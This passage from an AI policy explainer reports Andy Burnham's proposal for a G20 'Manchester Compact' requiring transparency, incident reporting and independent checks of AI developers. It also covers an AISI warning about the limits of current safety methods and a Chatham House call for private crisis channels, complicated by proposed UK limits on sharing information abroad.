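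Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. Under it, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check their work. He told MPs that these experts might work inside the companies' laboratories (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He was responding partly to a letter from AISI's directors warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nothing reliably shows they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

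The Chatham House paper warns that talks that need everyone's consent are too slow for an emergency, and recommends private channels between officials, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Even private channels may be awkward for Britain, because one of its proposed changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would limit information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence allies. This would include the United States and the EU but not Japan, which has its own AI safety institute.
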